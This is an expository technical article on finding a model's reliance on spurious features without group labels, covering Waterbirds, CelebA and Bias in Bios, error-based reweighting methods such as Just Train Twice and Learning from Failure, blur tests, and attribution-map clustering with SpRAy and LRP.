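# Finding a model's reliance on spurious features without group labels

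## The task: what is searched for, with what data, and what counts as finding it

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the available data but is not part of what the label describes. Properties that are part of it are called core features. If the task is to identify the species in a photograph of a gull over the sea, the bird's shape is a core feature. The sea is a spurious feature, because it helps only insofar as gulls and seawater tend to appear in the same pictures. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, link the word "spurious" to the tendency of such correlations to change when the data come from somewhere else.

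A model that learns from such pictures may come to rely on the sea, in which case the spurious feature is a shortcut of that model. Anyone who thinks of a spurious feature can find it by counting examples in the dataset, but whether it is a shortcut depends on the trained network, and two networks with the same training data can differ in how much they rely on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the decision rule rather than the feature, and defines it as a rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions.

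Reliance on spurious features has several other names in the literature. One is "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but actually took its cues from the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use the term "confounders" and complain that research communities with the same goal rarely cite one another. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of the lungs. The markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

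Many methods can remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature once someone has identified the feature and labeled the examples that contain it. Someone who inherits a trained model usually doesn't know what the feature is and has no such labels, so they have to find the feature before deciding what to do about it.

### Waterbirds, the worked example

Most methods for this problem have at some point faced the same set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They counted seabirds such as albatrosses and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set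 they put 95% of the birds of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the resulting counts:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The task is to classify the kind of bird, so the bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Each of the four inner cells is a group, which consists of all examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature. A group label identifies the cell an image belongs to. The minority groups are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, whose backgrounds point to the wrong class.

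A classifier that uses only the background, labeling land images "landbird" and water images "waterbird", gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. The 240 images it gets wrong make up the whole of the two minority groups. A classifier that labeled every image "landbird" would get 76.8% right.

Ordinary training does little to push a network beyond the background rule. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), over all n training examples. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples, so classifying all of them correctly instead of none would raise average accuracy by 1.2 points. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum, over the groups g, of the share of examples in g that the model classifies correctly, so small groups matter as much as large ones. The background-only classifier has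 an average accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks fall somewhere between following the background rule and learning the task. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it fitted every training image, including those from minority groups. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score. The fully trained network had apparently memorised the exceptions in its training set without learning to handle new ones. A search may therefore have no training errors to examine once a network has finished training.

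A low score in one group does not prove that the model uses the background, since that group might contain harder birds. Waterbirds allows a cleaner comparison because its makers split the test birds of each class evenly between the backgrounds. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report in *Just Train Twice* that their ERM model classified 96.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 72.6% on land; for landbirds the figures were 99.3% on land and 73.3% on water. In each class, accuracy was roughly 25 points lower on the mismatched background. Their worst-group accuracy of 72.6% is well above the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues and the 57.3% that Kumar reports, though all three come from standard training on the same data. A method's gain on Waterbirds therefore depends a good deal on which baseline it is measured against.

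### Why ordinary validation misses the shortcut

Practitioners usually check a model on a random portion of the data that they kept out of training. If they held out 1,199 images with the same make-up as the Waterbirds training set, about 46 would be landbirds on water and 14 would be waterbirds on land. The background-only classifier would score 95% again, which would seem to confirm that it works. According to Delzer and Bender, validation and test splits often contain the same correlation as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the model is used in a setting where the correlation is different.

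Even someone who suspected that the model relied on the background would learn little from such a set. With 14 waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and someone must sort the images by background before it can be computed.

The validation set that comes with Waterbirds, by contrast, splits each class almost evenly between land and water backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. The background-only classifier gets 600 of these 1,199 images right, or 50.0%, so its failure is obvious without group labels. Sagawa and colleagues point out that validation sets are not normally balanced this way. They could balance theirs because they made the images, and they did so to compare training methods under stable settings.

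The make-up of the held-out set can hide much of a model's weakness on particular groups, as Kumar's ERM network shows. It correctly classified 99.7% of landbirds on land, 77.8% of landbirds on water, 57.3% of waterbirds on land and 93.6% of waterbirds on water. Kumar reports an average accuracy of 85.8% on the balanced test set. Weighted by the training proportions, the same four figures average 97.0%.

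So a method's success on Waterbirds may depend on which held-out images it saw. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for shortcuts using a held-out set from the validation split. They describe this set as carrying the training correlation, but Sagawa and colleagues describe the validation split as balanced. Unless Vitry and colleagues re-split the data, their method had many more minority examples than a random split would have supplied.

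### CelebA and Bias in Bios

CelebA labels celebrity face photographs with yes-or-no attributes such as blond hair, eyeglasses and gender. The usual task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. This correlation was already in the photographs, so researchers can't fill out a validation set by compositing more images of blond men. Vitry and colleagues count 180 images of blond men in the test set.

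Bias in Bios is a text dataset of 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), who collected it for *Bias in Bios*, inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence. Work on shortcuts mostly uses a much harsher subset, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It has a training set of only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in both professions.

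In that training set, gender predicts the label perfectly because the minority groups are empty. A classifier that uses only gender therefore makes no training errors, and a method that looks for such errors finds none. Reweighting the training examples can't help either, because there are no male nurses to upweight. Marks and colleagues chose this as a worst case, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same pair of sets as a benchmark.

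### What a search can use and what it can return

Without group labels, the evidence has to come from the model itself. The easiest evidence to collect is in its outputs and losses: which examples it gets wrong, how large the loss is, and whether its answer changes when the input changes slightly. This requires no access to the network's internals, but it only shows that an example is unusual for this model. An image can be unusual for many reasons, such as a rare class, a wrong label, or a bird half hidden by reeds.

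Attribution maps give more detail, scoring how much each input part or internal unit contributes to one prediction. For an image, the scores can be shown as a heatmap over the pixels. A bright patch on the waves behind a gull is a direct hint that the model relies on the background. Pixel maps work less well when the cue doesn't occupy its own region of the image. Delzer and Bender note that properties such as background texture and an overall colour cast overlap in the image, and that maps computed at a deeper layer may separate them better.

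The remaining source is activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A method can look for directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable property, such as "sea" or "bamboo", and then test which ones drive the decision. This requires access to the network's interior, and a person or an automated method has to work out what each direction means.

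Methods described as "detection" differ as much in what they return as in the evidence they use. A method may return a list of suspect examples, a named feature (or at least a direction in activation space with sample images that let a person name it), or a less biased model.

A method can return a less biased model without identifying any spurious feature. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, is one example. It trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes, collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, and trains a new network on data in which those examples are repeated many times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 72.6% to 86.7%. Neither round of training uses group labels, and the result does not identify the cue the first network relied on. The 86.7% does depend on knowing the cue, because Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy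 on validation images sorted by bird and background. Someone who did not already suspect the background would not learn of it from Just Train Twice, and so could not correct how the data are collected or warn people still using the old model.

A list of suspect images helps a little in identifying the spurious cue, but doesn't identify it by itself. Kumar blurs each training image and flags those for which a fully trained network's prediction changes. On Waterbirds this flags 462 images, of which 169 belong to a minority group. Retraining with extra weight on the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, in a single run on this one dataset. But to find the cue, a person would have to look through the flagged images, nearly two thirds of which show birds on the expected background, and notice what the rest have in common.

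A method may return a feature other than the annotated one. On CelebA, Vitry and colleagues found directions that seem to track the shape and length of hair and match the gender annotation only weakly. Suppressing the directions their method selected raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. The search did poorly if judged by agreement with the gender labels, but hair length is a perfectly good answer if the aim is to find what the model relies on, since the task is to predict only hair colour. However, suppressing randomly chosen directions gave 45.4%, with a very wide spread between runs, so the evidence for these particular directions is only suggestive.

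### Unanticipated shortcuts, and where group labels come in

An unanticipated shortcut is one that the person searching had not named or suspected before the search. Whether a shortcut counts as unanticipated therefore depends on the searcher as well as the model. The background shortcut in Waterbirds was not a discovery for anyone, because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built it into the dataset.

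This limits what the standard experiments can establish. Marks and colleagues say their method removes unintended signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", and the procedure uses no gender labels. But they had chosen gender as the cue, and they also judged which of the model's internal features were irrelevant to the profession. The experiment supports the claim that the method can work without gender labels, but it does not show whether a judge who had never thought of gender would have recognised it.

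To label the background of 4,795 pictures, someone must already have thought of the background as a feature to label. Researchers can use such group labels at three points. In training, the labels directly determine which examples the algorithm favours, as in Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In tuning, researchers use the labels to choose settings such as the length of training. In evaluation, they use them only to compute worst-group accuracy, after everything else is fixed.

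| Method | Source | Evidence | Result | Group labels enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | losses by group | less biased model | training, tuning, evaluation |
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | errors | suspect examples, less biased model | tuning, evaluation |
| Blurring test | Kumar | changed outputs | suspect examples, less biased model | evaluation |
| Gradient probes | Vitry and colleagues | activations, errors | directions with sample images, less biased model | evaluation |
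| Feature trimming | Marks and colleagues | activations | named features, less biased model | evaluation |

Group labels count against a claim of discovery if they are used for tuning, but not if they are used only to evaluate an answer the method has already given. In a title or abstract, "without group labels" often means only that the labels were not used in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a small validation set with group labels, that its gains on Waterbirds and CelebA vanish without one, and that the practitioner must therefore already be aware of the spurious correlation.

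A method can also use knowledge of the spurious cue without using group labels. Vitry and colleagues rank directions by a score and treat those above 0.55 as biased. They chose that threshold after comparing the scores with the known cues, which they measured on Waterbirds as the amount of background in each direction's sample images. They kept the Waterbirds settings for CelebA, so CelebA is the fairer test of how the method would perform on a dataset whose spurious cue is unknown.

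## Using the model's errors to flag examples where the shortcut fails

On Waterbirds, a network that classifies birds by background alone gets exactly the 240 minority images wrong. Finding these errors requires only the class labels and the network's predictions, so someone who has never thought about backgrounds can still collect counterexamples to the shortcut.

Most error-based methods examine a network before training is over, because a fully trained network may have no training errors left. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) provided empirical support for this approach. It used datasets in which two properties of an image nearly always go together, such as Colored MNIST, where 99% of the images of each handwritten digit have the colour assigned to that digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit got only 50.3% right on test images where digit and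 colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% when its training images had no such correlation. When colour was the label and the digit was the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%.

The correlation became a shortcut only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature. In those cases, the loss on images that fit the correlation fell quickly to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell later. So for part of training, the network's errors were concentrated among the exceptions.

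### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes direct use of this period. Its first network, f_id, trains for T epochs, or passes over the training set, and the training images it then gets wrong form the error set

E = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : f_id(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}.

The second run trains a new model to minimise

λ_up Σ_{(x, y) ∈ E} ℓ(x, y; θ) + Σ_{(x, y) ∉ E} ℓ(x, y; θ),

where λ_up sets how much more an image in the error set counts than any other. In practice the training loop repeats each image in E λ_up times per epoch and shows the others once. Setting λ_up to 1 gives ordinary ERM. On Waterbirds the method worked well for T between 40 and 60 epochs and got worse on either side. If the first model trains for too long, it fits the exceptions as well and the error set empties.

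Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1% and reached 86.7% on Waterbirds. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice also lowered average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds.

For someone searching for a shortcut, the contents of the error set matter more than these accuracies. Recall is the share of a group's examples that the method flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the group. For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training set, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 87.5% (49 of the 56 images) and a precision of 19.1%. Those figures imply an error set of about 257 images. The paper also reports how over-represented each group is in the error set, which implies that the other images are roughly 136 waterbirds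 on water, 68 landbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land.

More than half of the error set therefore consists of waterbirds on water, whose background points to the right class. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. These images help the second model, whose worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7% without them. Replacing every flagged image with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). The second model appears to benefit from the mix of groups, including the larger share of waterbirds, rather than from anything particular about the flagged images.

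A person looking through the error set has to separate the two causes. Someone who viewed all 257 images together would see mostly waterbirds on water and might conclude only that the model has trouble with waterbirds. Sorting the images by class makes the role of the background much easier to spot. About 95% of the flagged landbirds are on water, compared with 5% of landbirds in the training set. Roughly a quarter of the flagged waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% of waterbirds in the training set.

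### Making the first model more biased

A briefly trained network has usually learned something about birds as well as backgrounds, which makes its errors a less reliable guide to the background. In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side and deliberately bias one of them. The biased network f_B minimises the generalised cross-entropy

GCE(p, y) = (1 − p_y^q) / q,

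where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p_y^q times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy (CE), the usual classification loss −log p_y. With q = 0.5, an image with p_y = 0.81 gets a factor of 0.9 and an image with p_y = 0.01 gets a factor of 0.1. Training thus concentrates on images that the network already classifies well, which early on are the ones that fit the shortcut.

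The second network, f_D, learns from the same images by cross-entropy, with each image weighted by its relative difficulty:

W(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / [CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_D(x), y)].

Suppose f_B gives a waterbird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird, while f_D gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water, if f_B gives 99% and f_D gives 90%, the weight is only 0.09. The weights change as both networks train, so there is no fixed error set.

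The deliberate bias was essential. On Colored MNIST with 1% exceptions, Learning from Failure reached 74.0% accuracy on uncorrelated test images. When the biased partner used ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training. On CelebA hair colour, the method raised accuracy from 70.3% to 84.2% on a test set balanced across groups, and from 52.5% to 81.2% on images that go against the correlation. Nam and colleagues did not use Waterbirds, but Liu and colleagues later ran the method and found a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, lower than Just Train Twice on both.

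Zhu, Cui and colleagues, in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, bias the first model by hiding the core feature from it. They start from CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and text in a shared space. Its text encoder turns "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" into two vectors, which form the rows of a matrix Z. Multiplying an image's features x by

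Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes everything that lies along those two vectors. A linear classifier trained on Πx has less information about the bird and has to get more of its accuracy from whatever else predicts the label.

This method makes use of the omitted-variable problem in ordinary regression. In a linear model, removing the core features changes the weight on the spurious feature from γ to γ + (r_sᵀr_o)/(r_sᵀr_s), where r_s is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining features cannot explain, and r_o is the same for the contribution of the removed core features. The weight rises if r_s and r_o correlate positively, as water and waterbirds do. The argument depends on the class names capturing the core feature and little else, which is uncertain for "waterbird" because its text vector may well encode some information about water.

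The training loss for this classifier also corrects for class frequency, which should reduce the kind of error that filled Just Train Twice's error set with waterbirds on water. The method then treats the misclassified images of each class as a separate pseudo-group. It trains a linear classifier to predict the pseudo-groups, correcting for their sizes, and adds up the weights for each class.

On Waterbirds, Project-Probe-Aggregate's biased classifier flagged about 102 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4% recall, 44.3% precision). Just Train Twice, on the same kind of CLIP model, flagged about 183 images, including 44 of the 56 (78.6% recall, 24.1% precision). This precision counts only the worst group, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean better detection of minority images overall. A perfect detector that flagged exactly the 240 minority images would have a precision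 of only 23.3% (56/240). At most 57 of the images Project-Probe-Aggregate flagged could be landbirds on water, so it must have missed at least two thirds of the 184 in that group.

The final classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, compared with 7.9% and 11.9% for ordinary training on the same features. Without the projection, it reached 81.6% and 70.0%, so the extra bias in the first model helped a lot on CelebA but only slightly on Waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues, too, selected their models by worst-group validation accuracy.

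### Clustering outputs in the first epochs

Whether a prediction is right or wrong is a coarse signal. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) found in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that Just Train Twice leaves many minority examples unflagged. Their method, SPARE, uses the network's output scores from very early in training instead of its errors.

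The theory behind it concerns a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first steps. During that phase, the contribution of a spurious feature s to the output for class c grows in proportion to

‖v_s‖² (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s}) / n,

while the contribution of the core feature grows in proportion to ‖v_c‖² n_c / n. The vectors v_s and v_c represent the two features in the input, n_{c,s} is the number of examples of class c that have the spurious feature, and c′ is the other class. For landbirds in Waterbirds, the count term is (3,498 − 56)/4,795 = 0.72 for the land background and 3,682/4,795 = 0.77 for the bird. The count term of a spurious feature can never exceed that of the core feature, so the background gets ahead only if it is the stronger signal in the image. That is plausible for a background that fills most of the frame.

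The background pushes the outputs for majority and minority images apart, so SPARE can separate them by clustering the outputs within each class after one or two epochs. It picks the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. Training then samples images from small clusters more often. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SPARE's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice. They used group labels in the validation set to choose the epoch for clustering, but from a much shorter list of candidates than other methods need.

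### Blurring the images after training has finished

Kumar objects that finding the right epoch usually requires group labels, so he looks for a signal in the fully trained network instead. He hypothesises that such a network classifies the majority images by a shared rule but has memorised the exceptions individually, which makes its predictions for them more fragile. His test flags images whose predicted class changes under a Gaussian blur with a 21-pixel kernel, about a tenth of the image width. The blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours. The test needs two predictions per image and has no threshold to set.

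On Waterbirds it flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. With 169 minority images among the 462 flagged,

- recall = 169/240 = 70.4%
- precision = 169/462 = 36.6%
- base rate = 240/4,795 = 5.0%

A random sample of 462 images would have contained about 23 from the minority groups. The table compares these results with those of the other detectors, first for waterbirds on land and then for the two minority groups together.

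| Detector | Source of the figures | Recall, waterbirds on land | Precision, waterbirds on land | Recall, both minority groups | Precision, both minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 49% | about 46% |
| Just Train Twice on CLIP | Zhu and colleagues | 78.6% | 24.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Zhu and colleagues | 80.4% | 44.3% | not reported | not reported |
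| Blurring test | Kumar | 69.6% | 8.4% | 70.4% | 36.6% |

Kumar then retrained the network from its original starting point, sampling equally from flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with true group labels. The results by group cast doubt on his argument that false positives do little harm because they only give extra weight to some majority images. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land, but only from 77.8% to 81.0% for landbirds on water, which reached 89.7% with true labels. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, so this group made up roughly 9% of the resampled data instead of the 25% it would get with true labels. Waterbirds on land made up about 13%, over ten times their original share.

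The flips may have another explanation. Blurring damages the bird more than the background, so a blurred landbird on water may change class because the water is still recognizable. If so, the test works on Waterbirds because the background cue survives blurring. A small cue, such as the copyright tag in the horse photographs, would not survive it, and the test might then flag the majority images. Kumar did only one run, and did not vary the size of the blur or compare the method with others under matched conditions.

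### Wrong labels in the error set

A wrong label causes the same kind of error as a counterexample. If an annotator marks a landbird in a forest as a waterbird, the background-only classifier gets it wrong, just as it does a real waterbird in a forest. Suppose that a share m of the images belongs to minority groups and that a share η of all labels is flipped at random. The classifier's errors are then the correctly labeled minority images and the mislabeled majority images. Mislabeled minority images drop out of the error set, because their wrong labels agree with the background. The precision is

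(1 − η)m / [(1 − η)m + η(1 − m)].

With m = 5%, as in Waterbirds, precision is 84% when 1% of the labels are wrong, 50% at 5%, 32% at 10% and 11% at 30%. These figures are for an ideal detector, whose error set would contain only minority images if every label were correct.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the contamination directly while studying attacks on training data. In one experiment, they added a small trigger pattern to majority-group images and labeled them as waterbirds. These planted images made up 1% of the Waterbirds training set. The error set of Just Train Twice contained 98.5% of the planted images, 94.6% of waterbirds on land, 36.9% of landbirds on water and 5.0% of the majority groups. A second attack, with 2% relabeled images, gave almost the same figures. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, such images cannot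 be distinguished from real minority examples by their loss. The near-total recall suggests that the error set would also include most ordinary wrong labels on majority images, although an attacker's choice of images is not typical of annotation mistakes.

The evidence on random labeling mistakes comes from the final model's accuracy. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels and tested AFR, a method that retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7% with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 52.9% with 30%. Mislabeled images among the high-loss examples can't explain the whole drop, because Group DRO, which uses group labels and doesn't have to guess which images are in the minority, also fell,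 from 90.6% to 52.2%. Jo and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains some mislabeled images even without added noise.

Their own method, POTER, doesn't use losses and favours training images that resemble validation examples from the minority groups. It still reached 85.3% with 30% of the labels flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that gives mislabeled minority images almost no weight, even with up to 40% of labels flipped. Both methods need a clean set of examples with group labels, so they can help only someone who already knows the cue. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) proposes selecting examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its errors. Someone who is only looking for the cue can more simply discard wrong labels by eye while going through the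 flagged images, as long as a person can see the correct class.

### Missing counterexamples and unnamed cues

The Bias in Bios training set with only male professors and female nurses contains no counterexamples, so a model's early training errors provide no information about gender. SPARE has the same problem because it cannot split the nurses by gender when all of them are women. Nam and colleagues state that their method, Learning from Failure, assumes counterexamples exist, and its accuracy drops as they become rarer. On Colored MNIST test images in which color and digit were uncorrelated, it reached 85.4% when 5% of the training images were counterexamples, but 63.4% when only 0.5% were. Ordinary training fell further, from 77.6% to 35.3%.

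Even when counterexamples exist, a person still has to work out what they have in common. Nam and colleagues suggest that hard examples could help people discover biases that no one has studied, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues tried it on Restricted ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious features. They looked at SPARE's clusters at a few early epochs, starting with those that had the most misclassified images, and noticed that the network mistook many frogs for insects. The insect class had split into two visibly different clusters. Grad-CAM attribution maps then showed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects.

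To check the finding, the researchers labeled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand. SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice, even though they had used the new labels to tune Just Train Twice. Retraining raised accuracy on the minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. The percentages reported for this group are all consistent with a test set of 26 frogs. If that is its size, retraining corrected a net three images.

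Green leaves are easy to notice when one cluster is full of them and the other is not. A hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray or a slight colour cast would be easier to miss, and an error set doesn't indicate which part of the image to look at.

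## Clustering attribution maps to separate the model's strategies

An attribution map shows where to look in only one image. Many maps look sound even when the model has a shortcut, because the cue is absent from many images, so a person would have to read a great many maps before concluding that a model has no shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which reduces this work by grouping similar maps. The idea is that similar maps come from the same way of reaching a decision, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call a prediction strategy.

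SpRAy can find a shortcut in images that the model classifies correctly. If a classifier recognises some horses by a copyright tag, the attribution maps for those images are bright at the tag. SpRAy can therefore work on a network that makes no errors on its training data. However, it needs the model to rely on the cue for only some images in a class. If every horse photograph had a tag, the maps might all fall into one cluster, although a person looking at that cluster could still notice the tag.

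### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The maps in this line of work mostly come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output score f(x) among the input pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. If neuron j has relevance R_j, each neuron i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j.

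Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to the activation of neuron j, typically the activation of i times the weight connecting them. If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. No relevance is lost between layers, so the pixel scores add up to f(x). A gradient-based map instead measures how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

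Attribution scores can be negative, which means that part of the image counts against the label being explained. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling faces in photographs where a bold watermark usually went with a smile. In one photograph of an unsmiling face, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against that label.

The backward pass can also stop at an inner layer, which gives a score for each internal unit instead of each pixel. These scores are hard to view as a picture, but a program can still compare them across images.

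### SpRAy step by step

The procedure usually runs on one class at a time.

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a small common size, which speeds up the analysis and leaves fewer numbers to compare. Written as a list of numbers, the map of image i is a vector h_i.
3. Build a graph that links each map to its nearest neighbours. The strength of a link can be the Gaussian kernel s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / (2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a similarity of zero.
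4. Compute the graph Laplacian L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each row of S.
5. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each map now has k coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
6. Look for an eigengap, which is a large jump between successive eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
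7. Cluster the maps by their new coordinates, and look at example images from each cluster.

The Laplacian works because D⁻¹S replaces the value at each map with a weighted average of its neighbours' values. If the maps form completely separate clusters, this averaging doesn't change a vector that is constant within each cluster, so multiplying that vector by L gives zero. Each separate cluster adds one eigenvalue of zero, and weak links between clusters push all but one of these eigenvalues slightly above zero.

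Suppose two of four horse photographs have maps that are bright on the horse, and the other two have maps that are bright on the tag. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs, ignoring each map's similarity to itself. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The jump from 0.2 to 1.9 suggests two clusters, and the second eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1), separates the horse maps from the tag maps.

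SpRAy doesn't name the clusters, so a person has to work out what the images in each one have in common and judge whether that is a valid basis for the model's decision.

### Cues that nobody had planted

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 everyday photographs and 20 classes of object. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural type of image classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, often in the lower left corner, and the model relied on it. The dataset was a popular benchmark, but people had not noticed the tag because they rarely look through all the images.

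The horse tag is the best-known example of a shortcut found with attribution maps, but SpRAy wasn't what first revealed it. The researchers noticed it when they read individual maps. SpRAy then recovered it from the horse images without being told about it, and returned four clusters:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in portrait-format images
- a source tag in landscape-format images
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

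The tag has two clusters, presumably because resizing portrait and landscape images to the same shape puts it in different places. So one cue can produce several clusters. The hurdles are also a spurious feature, though a person could have guessed that more easily.

The aeroplane class of the same dataset is better evidence that SpRAy can discover problems that researchers have missed. The researchers had already inspected maps from a neural network for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with the aeroplanes. SpRAy showed large eigengaps for the class, which led them to a cluster of images that the network recognised by their borders. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

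Tests on natural photographs can show that a search sometimes finds shortcuts, but not how many it misses. Large datasets of photographs are also harder to search. Most early applications of SpRAy used datasets with a few hundred images each, whereas ImageNet has millions of images in hundreds of classes, and someone has to decide which classes to inspect. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to automate more of this work and to identify quantitatively which classes contain artefacts. They analysed ImageNet, the Adience benchmark of face photographs, and the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion images.

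Anders and colleagues also explain why natural artefacts are harder to detect than trigger patterns planted by an attacker. A trigger has to override the real content of an image, so it affects the model more strongly than a natural artefact, which usually appears alongside real features of the class. They add that deciding whether a feature is an artefact often takes expert knowledge.

### Alzheimer's classifiers and the edge of the brain

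That decision can be difficult with brain scans. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 990 scans of healthy people. Skull-stripping, a common step that deletes everything outside the brain, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6% when the team replaced the stripped scans with black-and-white versions that lacked the texture of grey and white matter. Average LRP maps were brightest along the edge of the brain. The team concluded that skull-stripping had let the networks use the brain's contour as a shortcut.

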